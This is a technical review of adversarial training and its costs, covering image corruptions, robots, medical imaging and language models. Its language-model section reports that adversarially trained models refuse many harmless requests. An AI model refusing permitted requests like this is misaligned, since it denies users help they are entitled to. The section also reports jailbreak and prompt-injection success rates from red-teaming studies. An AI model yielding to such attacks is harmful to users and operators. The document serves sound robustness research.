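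In 2019, Yin and co-authors used spatial frequency to explain the wider pattern. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The researchers added one pattern at a time to test images and measured the error. Ordinary networks were very sensitive to fine patterns. Adversarial training, like augmentation with Gaussian noise, made networks less sensitive to fine patterns and more dependent on broad ones. This improves accuracy under noise, which disturbs fine detail, and blur, which removes it, but reduces accuracy under fog and low contrast, which mainly affect broad patterns.

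The OODRobustBench results fit this account, although they measure accuracy on images that are both corrupted and attacked. On average, CIFAR-10 models trained with L-infinity attacks lost 8 to 12 points of robust accuracy under three kinds of noise, 30 points under fog and 32 under low contrast.

Some models do much worse than average under noise. HAT, a published method, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Li and colleagues saw a similar but milder drop in models trained with some advanced augmentations. They do not explain these failures, and a test on the usual images would not have revealed them.

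If there is no attack, strong adversarial training is a poor choice for corrupted images. Averaged over corruptions and new datasets, PLAT had an error of 19.7%, compared with 35.4% for the PGD-trained network in the first table. Both are ResNet-18s, so the comparison is fairly direct. The top-ranked robust model is a far larger network, but its error was still higher than PLAT's, at 24.0%. These averages don't give the difference for each corruption.

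Kireev and co-authors concluded that adversarial training can be a strong defence against common corruptions if the radius is small. The ImageNet scores also support using a small radius. L-infinity training at 1/255 produced more than half of the largest gain in mean score seen at any L-infinity radius, with little loss of clean accuracy. A radius chosen to defend against a deliberate attacker is probably too large for a camera that only has to handle changes in weather.

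The order reverses when the images are both corrupted and attacked. The PGD-trained network kept 30.2% accuracy, while PLAT and CARD-Deck kept at most 0.5%.

Among adversarially trained models, accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy on most kinds of changed images, and robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts robust accuracy on changed ones. For most of the changes, Li and colleagues report an $R^2$ above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. The exceptions include noise, fog and contrast, and the models that depart from the line are mostly the strongest ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy did not predict robust accuracy on changed images, so a team needs to measure both clean and robust accuracy.

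The slope of the line matters as well as its fit. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on the usual images bring only about one more under fog. Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the trained set, which would have 66% robust accuracy on changed CIFAR-10 images and 43% on changed ImageNet images. These are rough estimates, since the best CIFAR-10 model had reached only 70.7% on the trained set, but they suggest that further progress on the standard test won't be enough.

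Averages over severities can also be misleading. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), a model's advantage under a mild change may not hold when the same kind of change becomes slightly stronger.

### New datasets and broken correlations

Test images can also differ from training images because they were collected differently. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that clean accuracy predicts accuracy on such images well. They call the difference between a model's actual accuracy and this prediction its effective robustness. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of video frames and 4.9 on another.

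An adversarially trained network may still be less accurate on video frames than an ordinary network of the same design. The prediction starts from the model's own clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowers. In Bunzel's matched comparison, the loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet. If each point of clean accuracy adds about one point on the video frames, the ordinary network would do slightly better.

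*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that the relationship with clean accuracy does not extend to L-infinity attacks, because ordinary models have little or no robustness to them.

Augmentation has a mixed record too. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo et al., 2020) found that augmentation and larger models can help when texture or local image statistics change. These methods did not help with some other changes, such as a new geographic location, and no method tested improved robustness consistently.

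In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on several image domains and found that their robustness to attacks generalised to an unseen domain. Visual similarity between the domains was not a good predictor of how much it generalised, so a team can't assume that a model will stay robust just because the new images look like the old ones.

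A harder case is a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the label in training but has no necessary connection with it. In one standard dataset, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on most of these images but misclassifies waterbirds on land.

Earlier work found that adversarial training can make this worse. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines when that happens. In its model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the core feature averages $\mu_1y$. The spurious feature averages $\mu_2y$ in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples and $-\mu_2y$ in the rest. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature carries no information about the label there.

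A simplified calculation gives the intuition. Over the whole training set, the average signals of the two features are

$$\mu_1 \quad\text{(core)}, \qquad (2\zeta-1)\,\mu_2 \quad\text{(spurious)}.$$

If the classifier gives both features positive weight, an L-infinity attack subtracts the same $\epsilon$ from each signal. The weaker signal loses a larger fraction of its strength, so the next classifier relies on it less. The table uses $\epsilon=0.3$ and assumes equal noise in both features.

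| Core mean | Spurious mean | Share $\zeta$ | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 70% | 20% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 95% | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15% | 22% |

L-infinity adversarial training should move the classifier towards the core feature in the first and third cases. In the second, where the spurious feature is easy to detect and almost always matches the label, this training should make the classifier rely more on the background.

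This matches what Wang, Pan and Wang found. L-infinity perturbations improved accuracy on balanced data when the bias was moderate, and also under strong bias if the core feature was easier to separate. Both L-infinity and L2 perturbations could reduce that accuracy when the bias was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate. L2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit. An L2 adversary concentrates its perturbation on the feature the classifier uses most, so the weaker feature does not necessarily lose the larger share of its signal.

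The evidence comes from linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. For the theory, Wang, Pan and Wang trained one classifier, used it to perturb the data and then trained a second. Full adversarial training gave similar results in their experiments, but they didn't compare it with weight decay. It is hard to measure how separable each feature is in real photographs, so a developer can't yet use the result to predict whether adversarial training will help. The practical response is to test on examples that break the suspected correlation.

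### Larger datasets and larger models

Training on more data might improve robustness to unseen perturbations without anyone having to specify them in advance. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their tests included random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, added objects, artistic renditions and the natural corruptions in the ImageNet-C benchmark. None of the tests used the model's gradients.

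They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that become wrong after the change. Ten times as much training data lowered this rate by 3.2 points on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4. But larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they obtained

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

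Ten times as much data adds only about half a point at a fixed model size. With 36 models of many designs, the fit can't separate the effects of data and model size exactly, but it suggests that model size explains most of the apparent benefit of data.

Data quality and model design also seem to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. Swinv2, a transformer trained on 14 million images, had a rate of 16.8%.

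The attack success rate leaves out images that the model already got wrong, so two models with the same rate can differ in accuracy on the altered images. The results also do not carry over to gradient-based attacks. In the ImageNet comparison by Kang and colleagues, pre-training on about a billion images raised a network's mean score against unforeseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0, but raised its L-infinity score only from 2.5 to 3.0.

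Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images, half of which had geometric patterns laid over them. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but it is closer to ordinary augmentation because it does not search for the pattern that raises the loss most. The networks generalised to new shapes and rotations of the patterns but not to new colours. Augmentation may therefore cover only the respects in which a new perturbation resembles those seen in training.

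People found the patterns much easier than the models did. Six participants averaged more than 93% accuracy at every opacity tested. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people identified correctly.

### Weight decay on modern networks

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of weight decay. Kang and colleagues used the same decay, 0.0001, for all the networks they trained themselves. Li and colleagues included models with various kinds of regularisation, but did not compare strong weight decay with adversarial training in otherwise identical networks. The models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested differ in design, data and training method all at once.

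The evidence reviewed here includes no test on modern networks of the 2018 claim that weight decay protects against a wider range of perturbations than adversarial training. The original support came mainly from linear models and a four-layer network without batch normalisation. In a network with normalisation almost throughout, weight decay works largely by changing the effective learning rate, so there is little reason to assume the protection carries over.

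To test this properly, researchers would train one modern architecture at several strengths of weight decay, with and without adversarial training, and repeat each run with different random seeds. They would hold the effective learning rate constant where possible, and report both accuracy and the drop in accuracy for each kind of perturbation. The strong results for augmentation can't replace such a test, because augmentation, like adversarial training, supplies examples of altered images, while weight decay gives the network no information about how an image might change.

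## What happens in robots, medical imaging and language models?

Most of the results so far come from classifiers that label single photographs. Researchers have also compared adversarial training with ordinary training in robots, medical imaging and language models, where a mistake can mean a crash, a wrong diagnosis or dangerous advice. Adversarial training usually made robots worse at their tasks. It lowered the accuracy of medical classifiers on clean images but raised it considerably on most corrupted ones. It made language models harder to attack but led them to refuse many harmless requests.

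### A robot that follows a person

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tests a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network classifies camera images as showing a signal to start, a signal to stop, or neither. A second network turns each laser scan of the surroundings into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "forward".

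The gesture network was pretrained on ImageNet. Lechner and colleagues retrained its last few layers on 1,825 images, using FGSM for the adversarially trained versions. They tested each version in seven scenarios and counted the misread gestures that wrongly started or stopped the robot.

| Training of the gesture network | Accuracy on training images, attacked at the training radius | Accuracy on clean validation images | Wrong starts and stops |
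|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (radius 0) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

At a radius of 1/255, clean error rose from 1.6% to 7.2%, but the number of wrong starts and stops stayed at 2. Some misreadings have no effect, for example when the network reads "start" while the robot is already following. At 2/255, the number of wrong starts and stops rose to 18.

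The training itself appears to have failed, judging by the first column. About 45% of the images show a person giving no signal, so a network that always answered "no signal" would have scored more than 32.5%. The network trained at 2/255 had therefore lost much of its clean accuracy without learning to resist attacks, even on its training images. Retraining only the last few layers may not have let the network change enough to learn this.

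For the laser network, Lechner and colleagues used a generalisation of adversarial training. They specified sets of scans in which something is less than 20 cm ahead, and trained the network never to output a forward command for any scan in them. A calculation bounds the worst case over each whole set, which proves the result for every scan in it. At safety level 1, three neighbouring laser beams must register the obstacle, while at level 2 one beam is enough. Level 3 also allows greater distance readings from the other beams.

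| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At level 1, the network fitted its training scans slightly better than the ordinary network did, but its generalisation gap grew from 14.1 to 22.9 points. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The level 3 network had the smallest gap, 4.1 points, but completed no scenarios.

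The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other three networks are provably immune to this. A team choosing between them has to weigh a failure that occurs only with a very unusual scan against failures in ordinary use.

### Why average accuracy hides these errors

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error by where they occur. A transient error is isolated, with the loss above some threshold at one input but below it at every nearby input. A conditional error affects a region of inputs, where the average loss is above the threshold although the average elsewhere is below it. A systematic error affects every input, as when a controller always steers slightly too far left.

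Suppose a robot's controller makes 30 decisions a second with 99% accuracy, which means 18 mistakes a minute. If the mistakes are scattered, each lasts a thirtieth of a second and the next decision can correct it. At the same accuracy, all 18 could come in a row while the robot passes through a gate, so that it follows wrong commands for 0.6 seconds and might hit the post. Each wrong movement also changes what the sensors record next, so a run of mistakes can take the robot into situations that its training data did not cover.

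The gesture network's errors were spread across the scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues classify them as transient. Even an isolated error can matter, because one misread image can start the robot, which then keeps moving until it detects a signal to stop. The laser network's errors were conditional. The stricter networks failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed, and the networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while moving forward, in situations close to those where training had penalised forward commands.

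The paper includes a theorem that the expected loss outside the specified sets is at least as high as the loss inside them. The proof assumes that the training loss stays above the limit enforced inside the sets, which is already most of the conclusion. The theorem also includes no comparison with ordinary training, so the robot trials are the better evidence.

### Larger networks and simulated driving

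A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models to find out whether newer methods had removed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. In their driving experiment, a network estimates the curvature of the road from a camera image and steers a simulated car. The training data came from summer and winter. They ran 100 simulations of each network in each of four conditions, including autumn and night, and counted how often the car left the road.

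Most of the ordinarily trained networks drove all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash, while no network adversarially trained at the larger radii could drive safely. Adversarial training also significantly worsened driving in the unseen conditions, especially autumn. Ordinarily trained networks drove best across all four conditions.

Stronger weight decay helped little. In the driving task, increasing it fivefold improved adversarially trained networks only at the smaller training radii. In the laser task, adding decay hardly affected ordinary training, but it lowered the validation accuracy of the widest level 1 network from 78.7% to 67.4%, with large differences between runs.

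The gesture results were more favourable to adversarial training. This time Lechner and colleagues retrained all the layers and collected 459 new test images that resembled real use. They measured robust accuracy on the validation images with an iterated form of FGSM at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
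| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial at 8/255, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Adversarial training did not reduce the large transformer's accuracy on the new images. Accuracy rose by three points, but that is within the variation between runs. A team that could choose any of these networks would give up 5.2 points of accuracy by choosing the robust one. Other networks failed completely. A ResNet-101 trained at 4/255 or 8/255 scored about 41.5%, which is roughly the share of test images with no gesture, so it almost certainly gave every image the same answer.

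Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the improvements from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. The driving results support a conclusion this negative, but the large transformer's do not. It gained 69 points of robust accuracy over its ordinarily trained version, though AutoAttack might have found more errors. Even so, 88.9% may not be good enough, because the earlier robot trials suggested that a gesture network needs more than 90% validation accuracy.

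Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports training such a model on examples of recovering from mistakes, a method closer to augmentation than to adversarial training. In the largest version, average success was 45 points higher than a baseline in ordinary trials, and 55 points higher when a person physically interfered, for example by moving an object. There were only ten trials per task. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) proposes measuring how such models behave under perturbed inputs as well as their success rate, since success alone gives an incomplete picture.

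The 2021 trials used a physical robot, so they can show that adversarial training may break a working controller. They are too small to give a failure rate for a deployed vehicle, and the driving results come from a simulator. Neither paper estimates the likelihood of an attack, which determines how much the ordinary network's vulnerability matters.

### Medical images that vary without an attack

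Medical images vary with the equipment, the scanning protocol and the patients, even if no one ever attacks the system. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training helps when images change. They trained three versions of the same Wide ResNet on each of five MedMNIST datasets of small medical images: tissue samples, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound.

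The base model was trained normally, and the robust model was trained with TRADES using L-infinity perturbations of 4/255. For the third version, Mouton and colleagues perturbed each correctly classified training image until the base model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a specialist, the image looks unchanged, so the label looks wrong. A network trained on these images can therefore do well on normal ones only by using faint patterns that small perturbations can reverse, which the researchers call nonrobust features.

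This third network reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. These are balanced accuracies, which average accuracy across classes so that common classes don't dominate. Medical images therefore contain fragile but useful patterns, like the weak features in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Adversarial training makes a model less likely to use these patterns.

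| Data | Model | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | Base | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | Robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Base | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Robust | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except on the chest X-rays, where the robust model was not the best. Under AutoAttack, the robust models kept 57% to 74% accuracy, while the nonrobust-feature networks had almost none. On corrupted images, the nonrobust-feature networks were usually only slightly better than guessing.

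Mouton and colleagues gave the base models the same label smoothing and weight averaging as the robust models and searched over many training settings. The comparison is therefore close to one between adversarial training and well-tuned standard regularisation.

For a scanner that nobody attacks, the better model depends on how many images are altered. If a share $p$ of the tissue images are corrupted as in this test, the robust model has the higher overall accuracy when

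$$20.89\,p \;>\; 12.47\,(1-p),$$

which means $p$ above about 37%. For the retinal scans, the threshold is about 24%. A clinic that can recognise most bad images and repeat the scan would do better with the base model. Even the robust model gets more than half of the corrupted tissue images wrong, so neither model should be reading them unsupervised.

The study did not test ordinary augmentation, the obvious alternative for such a scanner. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on similar changes might shrink the robust model's advantage.

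Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, did include augmentation. They compared seven methods on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound. Their method trains on attacked images and penalises differences between the network's predictions for clean, augmented and attacked copies of an image. They report that it was the most robust to attacks and generalised better when contrast changed, while keeping high clean accuracy. But the methods with augmentation trained on the same kinds of contrast change that appeared in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well they handle changes that nobody anticipated. They also tuned the training settings for the ordinary model and reused them for the others, which may have put adversarial training at a disadvantage.

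Real differences between hospitals may be milder than artificial corruptions. *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (2025) tested networks that outline parts of the heart in MRI scans. A network trained on one dataset scored 0.870 on a second dataset, compared with 0.882 for a network trained on the second dataset itself. A score of 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. Blending training images and adding a Fourier-based augmentation consistently improved the first network's score without using adversarial attacks. A shift this small gives little reason to accept a large loss of clean accuracy, though prostate scans showed a larger shift. However, *Noise Injection* (2025) reports that adding noise during training helped less as the sources of the training images differed more from one another.

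The MedMNIST study shows that high accuracy on ordinary test images does not guarantee that a medical classifier will stay accurate when image quality changes. But its images were only 32 pixels wide, its corruptions were artificial, and balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish a missed disease from a false alarm. A hospital would need results on scans from its own machines. Such outside tests are rare. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite an analysis of 516 studies of AI for diagnostic images, in which fewer than 6% included external validation.

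### Language models that refuse too much

For a language model, adversarial training usually means altering harmful requests to make a harmful answer more likely, then training the model to refuse them. The alteration can change the wording or shift the numbers that represent the words inside the model. Searching for such a shift takes less computation than searching for new wording because gradients can guide it. Any harmful answer counts as a failure, whatever the wording of the request. The counterparts to clean error are worse answers to ordinary questions and refusals of harmless requests.

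*MixAT* (2025) combines both kinds of alteration and compares the results with the original models. The table gives each score before and after adversarial training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench grades written answers to instructions. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 designed to detect excessive refusal. In the last column, the attacker succeeds on a harmful request if any of seven tests produces a harmful answer.

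| Original model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 56.2 → 55.8 | 61.4 → 54.3 | 98.8% → 74.0% | 100% → 15.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 60.8 → 59.1 | 73.3 → 55.6 | 98.0% → 40.0% | 90.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7 → 75.6 | 85.3 → 62.3 | 99.2% → 40.4% | 100% → 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 → 80.7 | 85.4 → 70.3 | 98.8% → 47.2% | 100% → 7.5% |

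The protection barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but written answers became noticeably worse and three of the four models refused more than half of the XSTest requests. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss both problems. XSTest is deliberately hard, however, and the largest model still answered 90% of 40 simpler harmless questions.

Much of the protection carried over to new attacks. MixAT trained on only one family of rewordings, but none of the five other attack types succeeded on more than 7.5% of harmful requests against the largest model. A model trained on the rewordings alone answered 92.0% of the XSTest requests, but for every harmful request, at least one attack succeeded. One attack type not used in its training succeeded on 55% of requests, compared with 17.5% against the original model. Adversarial training on too narrow a set of attacks can therefore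 make a model less safe against others.

A later test found a gap in MixAT's protection too. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained with MixAT's stronger variant. At least one attack succeeded on 75% of harmful requests, compared with 5% in the original evaluation. The two evaluations used different requests and scoring, but four of the five attack types in the later test still succeeded on at most 5% of requests. Nearly all the failures came from the fifth type, which uses varied, natural-sounding requests and had not been part of the training.

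Hu and colleagues then trained on requests from the same kind of generator, combined with shifts in the model's internal numbers. This lowered the attacks' combined success rate from 100% for both original models to 18% for Qwen2.5-14B and 36% for Llama3-8B. But the fifth attack was no longer unseen, so these figures don't measure how well the new method withstands unfamiliar attacks. MMLU scores changed by less than two points. The share of XSTest requests answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen and from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama. The original Llama model scored 98.0% in the MixAT evaluation, so these shares are comparable only within the study.

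More training data helped, as it did with images. In separate runs on the Llama model, the natural-sounding attack succeeded 54% of the time after training with one generated request for each harmful behaviour, and 22% of the time after training with 16. Refusals did not clearly increase. The choice of requests mattered more than their number. Training with 16 requests that rarely worked against the original model gave less protection than training with one that worked well.

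Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tried to widen the training set with a second language model that learned, without any examples of known attacks, to rewrite harmful requests. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to refuse the successful rewrites. The average harm score fell by 43.2% across five attack types held out of training. Protection was weaker against an attack that adapts over several turns, and on one test set the harm score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1.

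The loss in performance was again much clearer in some tests than in others. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, and the model refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role-play. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but those came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used in training, so this result shows only that the model remained helpful on familiar kinds of request. The XSTest result is a better indication of the risk with unfamiliar ones.

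*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind also used adversarial training on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5, to help it resist instructions hidden in material it reads. The detailed measurements above come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, tested without the filters and monitoring that a company may add to a deployed system.

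These studies can reveal that a particular model has a weakness or refuses too often, but they can't establish that a deployed system is safe, because its users and attackers will write requests that no test set contains. The estimates are rough even for known attacks. The 7.5% for the largest MixAT model is three harmful requests out of 40, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 20%.

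## How should a team choose and test a performance-critical model?

Adversarial training reduces errors on perturbed inputs but adds errors on clean ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are perturbed and how harmful each kind of error is. A team can start with a short calculation of this trade-off, then run tests to estimate the numbers in it.

### The break-even share of perturbed inputs

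Let $c$ be the clean error, in percentage points, that adversarial training adds compared with a well-regularised ordinary model, and let $g$ be the error it removes on perturbed inputs. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that arrive perturbed, and let $r$ be the cost of an error on a perturbed input relative to an error on a clean one. Averaged over all inputs, adversarial training costs $(1-q)c$ and saves $qrg$. It pays when the saving is larger than the cost, which means

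$$q \;>\; \frac{c}{c+rg}.$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, and it keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, then $c=5.9$ and $g=75.3$, and adversarial training is the better choice once attackers alter more than 7.3% of the inputs. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as an error on a clean one, the threshold falls to 0.8%.

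| Case | $c$ | $g$ | Threshold, $r=1$ | Threshold, $r=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, compared with the best ordinary model | 5.9 | 75.3 | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Attack, compared with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 2.4 | 75.3 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Mild corruption (hypothetical) | 5.9 | 5 | 54% | 11% |

A team that can use any model should measure $c$ against the best one it could deploy. If its hardware restricts it to one architecture, the baseline should be an ordinary model with that architecture, which usually gives a smaller $c$ and a lower threshold.

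The result depends heavily on $g$. If, hypothetically, adversarial training removes only 5 points of error on slightly blurred images, more than half of all images must be blurred before it lowers overall error. Strong adversarial training can increase error on corruptions such as fog, so $g$ may be negative for them. If it is, no share of foggy images justifies the training.

Most systems will meet several kinds of perturbation. Adversarial training then pays if

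$$\sum_k q_k r_k g_k \;>\; \Big(1-\sum_k q_k\Big)c.$$

Suppose 5% of images are foggy, with $g=-5$ and $r=1$, and attackers alter another 1%, with $g=75.3$ and $r=10$. The left side is −0.25 + 7.53 = 7.28 and the right side is 5.55, so adversarial training is worth using. If errors under attack do no more harm than other errors ($r=1$), the left side falls to 0.50 and adversarial training is no longer worth using.

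### When someone chooses the inputs

The formula suits fog or a dirty lens because how often they occur doesn't depend on the model. But attackers will attack a model more often if it is easy to fool, so $q$ is likely to be higher for the ordinary model than for the robust one, and no single value describes both.

Attackers can also pick the inputs on which the model fails. The robust model above still misclassifies 24.7% of attacked images. Someone with a copy of the model can test images in private and submit only one that works, so the error rate on submitted attacks is close to 100% for either model. If attempts are independent, someone without a copy needs about four on average to succeed, compared with one for the ordinary model, and has a 94% chance of succeeding within ten. The extra attempts needed are a useful protection if the system locks out a user after two or three failures,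 but not much of one if attempts are unlimited.

An attacker will also prefer perturbations outside the training set and aim for the mistakes that do the most harm, which raises $r$. For deliberate attacks, a team should therefore ask what resources the easiest successful attack requires and how much damage it does. An average over test images doesn't measure either.

A team can estimate $q$ for natural perturbations by having people check a random sample of inputs. If they check 3,000 and find none perturbed, the true share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. This works only for perturbations that people can recognise, and a sample taken in summer gives little information about the following winter.

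When the plausible range of $q$ includes the threshold, it helps to compare how many errors each wrong choice would add. In the CIFAR-10 example with $r=1$, choosing the robust model adds 5.9 errors per 100 inputs if nothing is perturbed, while choosing the ordinary model adds 10.3 if 20% of inputs are attacked. A team that can't narrow the range might choose the model with the smaller possible increase in errors, or use one of the compromises described below.

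### Which models to train

To measure $c$ and $g$, a team needs an ordinary baseline with the same architecture and training data as the robust model, including any generated images. Bunzel gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy. Without a baseline, a buyer can't tell whether making the model robust lowered that accuracy by 2 points or 10, and a 10-point loss might make the model unusable.

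The baseline should also have well-tuned weight decay and ordinary augmentation. Otherwise, the team may credit adversarial training with benefits that methods needing less compute would have provided. It is best to keep two ordinary models, one with weight decay tuned for the lowest error on clean held-out images and the other for the lowest error on perturbed ones. Comparing them shows how much robustness weight decay alone can provide on this problem, which the published comparisons on modern networks have not settled. The adversarially trained models need their own tuning too, with early stopping based on held-out robust error.

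The computation needed for training limits how much of this a team can do. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training with $K$ attack steps per update takes roughly $K+1$ times as much as ordinary training. The table assumes the same number of updates in each case.

| Attack steps per update | Cost relative to ordinary training | Time if ordinary training takes 10 hours |
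|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 1 | 10 hours |
| 1 (FGSM) | 2 | 20 hours |
| 7 | 8 | 80 hours |
| 10 | 11 | 110 hours |
| 20 | 21 | 210 hours |

Computing the loss on the clean image as well takes about as much compute as one more attack step. Single-step training only doubles the compute of standard training, but the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had no accuracy under PGD, so a team that trains this way has to test with a stronger attack. Tuning weight decay also adds compute, because each strength needs its own training run.

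Suppose a team tries five strengths of weight decay for ordinary training, and three strengths at each of two radii for seven-step adversarial training. Counting each adversarial run as eight ordinary ones, running every setting once takes as much compute as 5 + 6 × 8 = 53 ordinary runs. Repeating the two best ordinary models and the best model at each radius with two more random seeds adds 36, for a total of 89. Running every setting with three seeds would take 159.

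The repeats are important because networks trained in the same way with different seeds can differ by a percentage point or more, which is as large as many published improvements. The choice of test images adds further uncertainty, with a standard error of about 0.2 points for 10,000 images and a 5% error rate. A team can estimate this uncertainty for any measure with the bootstrap, which involves drawing new test sets at random from the existing one, with replacement, and seeing how much the result varies. The bootstrap doesn't capture differences between training runs.

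Rare failures need much larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.1%, a team must test it on about 3,000 independent cases and see no errors. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million such cases. Consecutive video frames are not independent cases. If the system acts over time, as the robots did, the team should also count runs of mistakes and failed tasks.

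### What to test them on

The team should keep several kinds of perturbation out of training and tuning and use them only in the final test. Good candidates come from fault reports and the sensor's known weaknesses, such as dead pixels, glare or lost data packets. If the team adjusts its models after seeing the results on one of these perturbations, it is no longer unseen, and the next test needs a new one.

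For each kind of change, the test should cover every strength from zero to the point where people can no longer do the task. Testing at a single strength can mislead because the error curves of two models may cross, as those of the small and large networks did in 2018. The curve also helps to check the attack. The attack isn't working if measured robust error falls as the radius grows, or if the model still beats guessing at an L-infinity radius of 0.5, where every image can be turned grey.

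A test should add perturbations at the point where they would enter in deployment, before any processing. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images while simulating the resizing, compression and screenshots that images go through online. They changed only a strip at the top or bottom of each image and optimised the change to survive the processing. Detectors that were nearly perfect on clean images then classified many fakes as real. A test that adds perturbations after compression would not show this weakness. The study is small, and its tables give very different failure rates for similar attacks, so it is better evidence that such attacks work than of how often they do.

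The attack must also suit the model, because some designs hide the gradients that standard attacks need. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes a classifier that compares an image's features with the average features for each class. Because this design obscures the gradients, the paper introduces a separate attack to evaluate it fairly. If an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds on images where gradient-based attacks failed, the gradients may be obscured, since gradient-based attacks have more information and should normally do better.

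Finally, the team should measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A system that refers uncertain cases to a person depends on it, because a confidently wrong answer never reaches the person. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the $n$ predictions into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

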